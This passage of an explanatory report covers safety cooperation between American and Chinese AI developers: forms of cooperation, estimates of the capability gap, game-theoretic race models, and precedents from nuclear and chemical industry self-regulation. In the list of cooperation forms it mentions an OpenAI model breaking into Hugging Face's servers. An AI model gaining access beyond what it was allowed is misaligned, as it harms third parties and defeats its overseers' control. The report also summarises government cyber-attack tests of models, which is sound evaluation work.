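# Safety cooperation between Western and Chinese AI developers

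## What is safety cooperation between AI companies across borders?

Competing AI companies cooperate on safety when they act together, or agree to act alike, to make their systems less dangerous. This cooperation crosses borders when the companies answer to different governments. Cooperation between Western and Chinese developers is the hardest case, because nearly all of the most capable models come from the United States and China, and the two governments treat each other as rivals in AI.

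The companies in question are frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A general-purpose model can write software, solve chemistry problems and draft contracts, so its developer cannot list in advance everything that users will do with it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, for example through AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks or loss of human control over AI systems. This definition excludes many other problems that AI law deals with, such as biased hiring tools and copyright disputes, however serious they are.

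Training a model produces the numbers, called parameters or weights, that are needed to run it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can run, alter and test the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells access. Open weights make outside scrutiny easy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). But anyone who runs a model this way can also alter it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

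It matters little to the victim of a cyber attack which country the attacker's AI model came from. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. An attacker could use any of these models against a clinic or a supplier in any country. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result applies to small, poorly protected systems and falls far short of catastrophe. More capable models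 could do more harm, and attackers could still use them across borders.

### From parallel promises to agreed limits

Scholars do not agree on what "cooperation" covers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for both coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration, in which they pursue shared goals jointly. Finer distinctions are helpful for companies, so the forms below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

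1. Parallel promises: 16 companies made the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies made the Chinese AI Safety Commitments that December.
2. Exchange of safety methods: members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, share safety and security information.
3. Warnings of incidents: a developer whose model breaks into another company's servers, as an OpenAI model did to Hugging Face in July 2026, quickly tells its rivals what happened and how.
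4. Testing each other's models: in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models.
5. Common standards with outside checks: developers adopt the same danger thresholds and let an independent body inspect whether they apply them.
6. Agreed limits on development: two developers each hold back a training run until both have safeguards that they have settled on together.

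The order follows how much each form requires a company to give up and how much it lets the others verify. A company can make a promise without revealing any secrets, but rivals can't tell from the text alone whether it keeps that promise. To warn of an incident, a company must admit a failure to its competitors. Letting a rival test a model before release gives that rival access to a product the company depends on for income. A limit on development directly reduces income, and few companies would accept one without some way to check that the others were complying.

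This order is only rough, though. Two developers could each observe a limit in their own country. Bucknall and colleagues would class that as coordination, as they would a pair of parallel promises, although observing the limit would demand far more of the developers. A frank phone call about a dangerous flaw might also do more good than a weak shared standard.

Supporting a limit is also different from agreeing to observe one. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), by October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some kind of slowdown, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow.

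### Companies, diplomats and experts

Official diplomacy takes place between governments. US and Chinese leaders first put AI on a summit agenda in 2023, their officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two heads of state agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues, who give these dates, judge that the two governments cooperate much less than universities or industry do. Governments can make binding rules and allow or block cooperation between companies, but they do not train the leading models. The company that built a model holds much of the knowledge about how it fails.

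Track 2 dialogue means unofficial talks between experts from different countries. In Track 1.5 talks, officials also attend. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings that has issued several consensus statements, is an example of Track 2 dialogue. People at such meetings can speak more freely than diplomats, but they cannot commit a company to anything. If an employee of a frontier developer attends in a private capacity, this does not count as cooperation by the employer.

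Ordinary research and business ties, such as a joint laboratory or a co-authored paper, count as safety cooperation only if their purpose is to reduce danger. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in China since 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, though American researchers write most AI safety papers without foreign co-authors. These ties help people get to know and sometimes trust each other, but they can also speed up the development of more powerful systems, as residual networks did.

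### Who the developers are

"Western" in this field mostly means American. The best-known European developer is Mistral AI, in France. In March 2026, its top model scored 1,416 on Arena, a public ranking based on human votes, while the leading model scored 1,503. The table shows the main companies and how they release their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists the form of access for many of these models.

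| Developer | Country | Main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Closed |
| OpenAI | US | GPT | Main models closed; gpt-oss-120b (2025) open |
| Google | US | Gemini, Gemma | Gemini closed; Gemma open |
| Meta | US | Muse, Llama | Mixed: Muse Spark closed, Llama 3.1 open |
| xAI (also SpaceXAI) | US | Grok | Grok 4 closed |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V and R series | Open |
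| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | GLM | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Mixed: many smaller models open, Qwen 4 closed |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao, Seed | Dola-Seed-2.0 closed |

Several other Chinese companies, including Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent, also build large models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai fit the common generalization that Chinese companies publish their models and American companies do not, but Alibaba and ByteDance are exceptions. The generalization is also becoming less accurate for American companies. In late November 2026, a small open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab matched an Alibaba model of the same class, though Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model of any size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

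### How large is the capability gap?

Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from almost nothing to about eight months, and most of the difference comes from the choice of metric.

The smallest estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models come from human votes. On Arena, people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) expresses this 39-point difference as a 2.7% lead and calls the gap "effectively closed". The percentage means little because these ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing anything else. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American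 model in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported that the gap had fallen from more than 1,300 points in 2023, but that number was the leading American model's score, not its lead. Stanford HAI also cites other researchers' warning that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

Epoch AI measures how long Chinese models take to reach a level that an American model has already reached on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and every model at the frontier was American. Epoch's newer figure of four months, for the period since January 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones. It leaves out Chinese companies' closed models, so it isn't an estimate of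 the US–China gap, even though the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leading American models depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's published results put the model about two months behind. CAISI (2026) chose and ran nine tests, some of them non-public, and estimated a gap of about eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed almost equally on competition mathematics, with both scoring 96% on one set of problems. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. Across all nine tests, CAISI's ratings imply that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. Old public tests hide such a gap because all strong models score near the maximum and the questions may have leaked into training data.

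CAISI is part of the US government, a rival of China's, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. The Decoder's stronger objection is to the trend in CAISI's chart, which shows the American lead widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, showed it staying roughly constant.

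The measured gap also depends on timing, since Chinese models look closest to the frontier in the weeks after a major release. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it beat the best American models in a test of web-page coding, and Axios ran an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI found it well behind at hacking. On the simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. By mid-September, newer releases had pushed it from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Older Chinese models had still gained ground in cyber skills. UK AISI, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind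 closed models, against six to ten months through most of 2025.

Autumn estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ widely. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% on LiveBench, a set of automatically scored tests, with 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Part of that difference reflects new models, and part reflects a recent change in the index's method that disadvantaged the Chinese models. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The "nine months" in its headline is a projection of how far the lag could grow if American measures against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs,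 hold Chinese developers back further.

Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the gap between Western and Chinese models in late 2026, though the gap is smaller in everyday chat and larger on difficult tasks that a model must carry out alone. All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any that either side keeps in its laboratories.

### The position in late 2026

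Leading AI developers in the United States and China have made similar safety promises, but they made them separately and have little direct exchange with each other. The newest opening for cooperation is between the two governments, which agreed in September 2026 to begin an official dialogue on advanced AI.

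## Why would rival developers cooperate, and would it lower the risk?

A developer that delays a model for extra safety tests bears the whole burden of the delay, but everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the smaller chance of catastrophe. If those competitors don't delay, it may also lose customers to them. So every developer can want a safer industry and still cut its own testing. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. The developers would all be better off if they all delayed, but each expects to do better by not delaying, and cooperation would let them delay together.

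In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard.

### How a race makes AI more dangerous

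*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so adding safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with *e* = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

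Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. This is plausible, since developers know their budgets but not how hard the remaining problems are. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes its victory more dangerous, but this extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n* with *n* teams. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that is more than 1. With more rivals, each team is less likely to have won anyway, so the extra danger matters less to it and it cuts safety further.

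If every team knows how capable all the teams are, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up sees no point in overtaking it. Its safety level is then Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. The risk is lower when teams don't know these capabilities, because a small cut in safety is then less likely to decide the winner than in a race that everyone can see is close.

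The table uses these formulas with μ = 2, so teams can differ in capability by up to twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

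There are exceptions where more teams or more information can lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and if capability matters a great deal, a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

The result about information depends on teams choosing once and being unable to bargain or respond to what the others do, so it may not count against cooperation, even though cooperating developers would learn more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They recommend reducing enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects or common aims. In the table, halving the enmity roughly halves the risk for two informed teams. Enmity is probably greater between an American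 and a Chinese developer than between two American ones, if only because their governments also care who wins.

### When is it rational to cooperate?

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety trials. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, suggest in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs too expensive to sell. These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay.

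To find out when a developer would cooperate anyway, they consider two companies that can each develop responsibly or not. Let *p* be the probability that the other company cooperates. Cooperating is rational if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is the payoff if both cooperate, *b* the payoff from cooperating alone, *c* the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and *d* the payoff if both defect. Five conditions for cooperation follow:

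- High trust: each company thinks it likely that the other will cooperate (*p*).
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate (*a*).
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone does not lose much (*b*).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting the other's restraint (*c*).
- Shared downside: both suffer if neither cooperates (*d*).

The conditions affect one another. A company that sees less to gain from cheating is also easier for its rival to trust. Askell and colleagues propose four ways to improve these conditions: correct false beliefs about the risks and about rivals, do joint research, open development to more outside scrutiny, and reward high safety standards. Their argument assumes that being first brings a real advantage, which they admit may be false, since late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. In that case, developers would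 have little reason to skimp on safety.

### A worked example

Two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses to be Careful or Fast. If they choose alike, they split the prize equally. If only one is fast, it takes 80 and the careful one takes 20. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both are careful, 12% if one is fast and 15% if both are. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each developer a further loss, so that

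payoff = (1 − chance of disaster) × share − chance of disaster × loss.

With a loss of 100, a fast developer facing a careful one gets 0.88 × 80 − 0.12 × 100 = 58.4. All the numbers are invented for illustration, and only the loss differs between the two columns.

| | Loss of 100 | Loss of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47 each | 41 each |
| One fast, one careful | Fast 58.4, careful 5.6 | Fast 22.4, careful −30.4 |
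| Both fast | 27.5 each | −17.5 each |

With a loss of 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by going fast whether its rival is careful (58.4 rather than 47) or fast (27.5 rather than 5.6). Both therefore go fast and get 27.5, although each would get 47 if both were careful. Trust doesn't change this, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by going fast.

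With a loss of 400, the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A developer now does best to match its rival. If the rival is careful, being careful yields 41 and being fast yields 22.4. If the rival is fast, being careful yields −30.4 and being fast yields −17.5. Neither developer therefore gains by switching alone, whether both are careful or both are fast. With these payoffs, Askell and colleagues' inequality implies that a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 41% likely to be careful too. This threshold falls as the loss grows, from about 65% for a loss of 300 to about 15% for a loss of 600.

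The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a loss of 214. Above 830, being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does.

Suppose one developer expects a loss of 400 and the other a loss of 100. The less worried developer goes fast whatever the other does. The more worried one expects this and goes fast too, because going fast gives it −17.5 and being careful gives it −30.4. Both would prefer that they both be careful, but goodwill from the more worried developer cannot bring that about. This matters a great deal because American and Chinese developers may judge the danger differently.

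Trust helps only if both sides believe that the danger is large. If one side doesn't, its incentives have to change. A penalty of 12 for going fast would make mutual care stable even at a loss of 100, and a penalty of 22 would make care the best choice in every case. Cutting the fast developer's share of the prize from 80 to 67 would also work, because that developer would no longer gain by exploiting a careful rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma view on the related grounds that racing raises the risks, that people may overestimate what the winner gains, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

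Developers' incentives to cooperate may also differ by subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, companies could agree on testing methods long before they could agree on limits to development.

### Do other models agree?

In several recent models, as in the example, cooperation becomes easier as the danger grows. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simpler game that becomes a stag hunt once the probability of catastrophe passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss from catastrophe. This threshold is 10% if the loss is nine times as large as the value of winning, and 50% if the two are equal.

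*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a much richer model. Two companies continuously choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances independently at a steady rate. A disaster that ends both companies' profits is possible only if the more advanced company goes beyond what that knowledge can handle. At low risk, the companies can't sustain pacing (slowing down so that safeguards can keep up). At medium risk, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both stable. At high risk, pacing remains stable, but unconditional racing does not.

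The boundaries between these cases are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed, α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races immediately. This difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep both companies racing when both would be better off pacing.

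*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that both sides race however large the catastrophe would be. Each fears that the other will get there first, and because the catastrophe would strike both whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect the choice between going first and holding back. The disagreement is about whether a developer's own restraint lowers the risk. In the worked example it does, but only from 15% to 12% if the rival is fast, so a developer that doesn't expect its rival to hold back has little reason to be careful. The pessimistic result is convincing for developers that regard a rival's race as inevitable, but much less so for those that can see the rival holding back.

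*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which safety falls to the lowest workable level. In its formula, each side's payoff includes its own capability minus a weighted share of its opponent's, but no term for disaster, so neither side has a reason to hold back. The formula may still describe how some governments think, and such a government can put pressure on a developer that would rather be careful.

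### What the worked example leaves out

The example has only two developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a company that had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. In this model, if one company credibly commits to more safety, its rivals slow down too.

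Cooperation is usually easier when developers deal with each other repeatedly, because one that cheats can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues point out that this can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by cooperating if the others do too. They also note that very rapid progress would weaken this effect, since a developer with a decisive lead need not fear retaliation.

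People seem to respond to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on their opponent's earlier moves. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Companies with boards, lawyers and regulators may behave differently, but the result is a reason to worry about developers that are trying to catch up, as most Chinese ones are.

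Governments can change every payoff in the game between developers. They can fine the fast developer, subsidise the careful one or order a company to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for the rewards, disregard for the danger to others, and the contest for position. Cooperation can't cure impatience, because a developer with no rivals would still be impatient, but governments can help reduce it.

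The most serious omission is that developers can cheat in secret. They use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breach months late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a company that cheats builds a lead during this delay and keeps it even after its rival starts racing in response. At medium risk, companies therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Placing an independent evaluator in each company could shorten the delay. Racing tends to lengthen the delay because it promotes secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns.

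This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model information adds to the danger. Teams in that model choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only adds pressure. Fudenberg and Koh let companies respond to each other, so a company that sees a breach can punish it. This is closer to how developers behave, since they release new AI models every few months and study each other's closely.

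Transparency can still backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can stop but can't restart, and that don't know whether their rival is rational enough ever to stop. If the companies trust each other very little, they race until disaster strikes. With medium trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Somewhat better monitoring can then make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Much better monitoring removes this temptation. A partly effective inspection scheme could therefore do less good than its designers hope.

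### The case against cooperation

Safety research can make AI more powerful. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents, but it also makes the model more useful, which speeds up the race. Even work that only improves safety can raise the risk. Suppose the two developers in the worked example, facing a loss of 400, share a method that halves every chance of disaster. Going fast against a careful rival now has an expected value of 51.2, compared with 45.5 if both are careful, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If both developers were careful before and now go fast, the risk rises from 2% to 7.5%.

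However, if both were already fast, which is closer to the situation in 2026, the shared method would cut the risk from 15% to 7.5%. The kind of safety work also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, lowering the risk at any given level of capability encourages companies to race, but faster progress in safety encourages pacing because it shortens the wait for safeguards. Rivals would therefore do best to share methods that make careful development quicker.

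Agreements may also protect the companies that already lead. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who say that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. The race models give this objection some support, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that fewer, larger companies can mean less risk, which favours incumbents. A company's public call for common rules doesn't reveal its motive, because it might make the same call out of fear or greed. Slowing a race could also delay benefits to the public. Robert de Neufville, summarising a review he wrote with Seth Baum in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, notes that races could bring beneficial AI sooner.

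Askell and colleagues reply that companies can agree on a minimum of safety and still compete on everything else. An agreement to test for dangerous capabilities doesn't restrict prices or products, and it can exempt small companies whose models are far from the frontier. An agreement to limit development is harder to defend this way because it does restrict the product. Competition law has to distinguish between these two kinds of agreement.

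A pledge may reassure people without protecting them. In the worked example with a loss of 100, a promise to be careful changes nothing, since a developer does better by breaking it whatever the rival does. With a loss of 400, a developer that believes a false promise ends up with −30.4, the worst result in the table. Real promises are also vaguer than the example's choice between Careful and Fast, so it may be unclear whether anyone has broken them. Companies in other industries have sometimes regulated themselves to avoid government regulation, and Askell and colleagues suggest that self-regulation may need an outside body with real sanctions to succeed. These problems are a good reason not to rely on promises alone, but they are only a weak argument against making them. Developers can start with a small promise that others can check and add to it step by step, so that neither side risks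 much at any stage.

Finally, developers outside an agreement may gain from it, and the models differ on how outsiders would respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one company credibly does. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the company behind develops at full speed until it has caught up. Risk in their model depends only on the most advanced company, so an outsider adds none until it takes the lead. This understates the risk from outsiders whose weaker AI models can already help an attacker, but it helps in estimating how long an incomplete agreement might last. If Chinese AI models trail by about half a year, American developers who agreed only among themselves would have roughly that long before a Chinese developer could overtake them. An agreement among Chinese developers alone would leave out the most capable AI models from the start.

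## What do safety agreements among companies in other industries show?

Race models can show when a safety agreement would benefit companies, but not whether real companies would keep it. Companies in other hazardous industries have made such agreements for decades, some of them between companies in rival states. Nuclear operators review each other's plants. Chemical makers follow a common code of safe management. Chip makers have jointly cut their emissions of certain greenhouse gases, and companies that make DNA to order have agreed to screen their customers and orders.

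The results vary widely. The chip makers cut emissions by three times as much as they had promised. The chemical makers' code probably did not reduce pollution, but it may have prevented accidents.

### Nuclear operators

The explosion at the Chernobyl power plant in 1986 convinced reactor operators around the world that an accident at one plant could make all of them lose public support. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989, before the Cold War had ended. About 150 organisations from 31 countries came to sign the charter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). They wanted to prevent accidents and improve the industry's image.

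WANO now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors. World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, written when WANO had somewhat fewer members, describes it as linking every operator of a nuclear power plant in the world. China connected its first nuclear power plant to the grid in December 1991, so no Chinese company was running a commercial reactor when WANO began. WANO has since opened a branch office in Shanghai, in addition to its regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

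WANO's main method is the peer review. A team of specialists from other operators visits a plant, watches how people work there and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice. Ingemar Engkvist of WANO stressed in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that this is not an inspection, because the team does not check whether the plant obeys national regulations. The team leaves the plant a list of recommendations, and WANO later checks whether the plant has an effective plan for acting on them. The first review took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992, and WANO completed its 200th in 2003. That year it also began to review new reactors before they started up.

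WANO members also report what goes wrong at their plants. Since 1998, WANO has issued reports on the most significant events so that other operators can avoid the same mistakes. It has collected performance indicators from its members since 1990.

WANO gives a review report to the operator and does not publish it. The usual argument for this is that people are franker when what they say cannot be used against them. A regulator could use a published report to justify a fine, a newspaper could run a story on it, and a local opponent could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. A plant manager who expected any of these would show reviewers only what looked good. But confidentiality also prevents the public and independent researchers from seeing whether a plant acted on the recommendations.

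The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) can't close a plant. Membership is voluntary, although members commit themselves to particular standards and other obligations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. It is hard to judge from WANO alone whether peer pressure is enough. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, provides better evidence. WANO copied many of its programmes from INPO, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*.

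INPO was backed by a regulator that could shut plants down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) recounts that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then carry out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work the paper discusses, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He also pointed to advantages that many industries lack: INPO had few members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the Commission was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". WANO uses INPO's methods, but no international regulator can shut down a reactor, so WANO depends on pressure from each country's own authorities.

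Nobody can reliably measure how many accidents WANO has prevented, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to compare before and after its founding, and there is no comparison group of non-members. The operator of the Fukushima plant, where reactors melted down in 2011, belonged to WANO. Afterwards, WANO set up a commission of 14 chief executives and senior managers from 12 countries, and some of the commission's proposals were meant to strengthen and restructure WANO itself. The accident shows that a plant can take part in peer review and still be badly prepared for a disaster, though it doesn't prove that peer review is useless.

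### Chemical makers

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies were already unpopular. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In the industry's own polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to save its reputation.

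The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, responded in October 1989 with a programme named Responsible Care. All of the association's member companies, about 180 in total, had to adopt the programme. It consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

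The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. Members had to reduce their waste continually, for example, but chose how much and how. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this rule by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had expelled none for this reason. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason for this approach was competition law, which often limits how far an association may punish its members.

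Responsible Care later spread to other countries, but the main evaluations all use data from American plants, so they can't show how Chinese chemical companies respond to such a code.

#### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their study covers 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of each size and type normally emitted each year and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

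Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to join, as were large and well-known companies. This fits the idea that a code attracts both companies with a reputation to protect and companies that want to deflect criticism. After 1990, members cleaned up more slowly than other companies. In the main company-level estimate, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members.

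King and Lenox also compared each company's plants with similar plants elsewhere. Members improved more slowly on this measure too, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they tracked each company over time and looked for a change after it joined or left. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so that test had little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up the reduction of pollution, and weaker evidence that it slowed it down. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large improvements that the programme did not cause.

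A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and found a worse result. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

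Any such study is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those with the hardest clean-up ahead join to get help, the programme will look bad even if it works. The study therefore uses reasons for joining that are unrelated to the plant in question. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. If many such plants pollute more after joining, membership is a likely cause.

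This reasoning fails if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey quickly reaches Louisiana, because then the pressure in New Jersey affects both plants directly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for such problems, but the tests can't rule them out completely. The exact figure of 15.9% is less certain than the finding, shared by both studies, that membership brought no visible reduction in pollution.

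#### Fewer accidents, but little effect from certification

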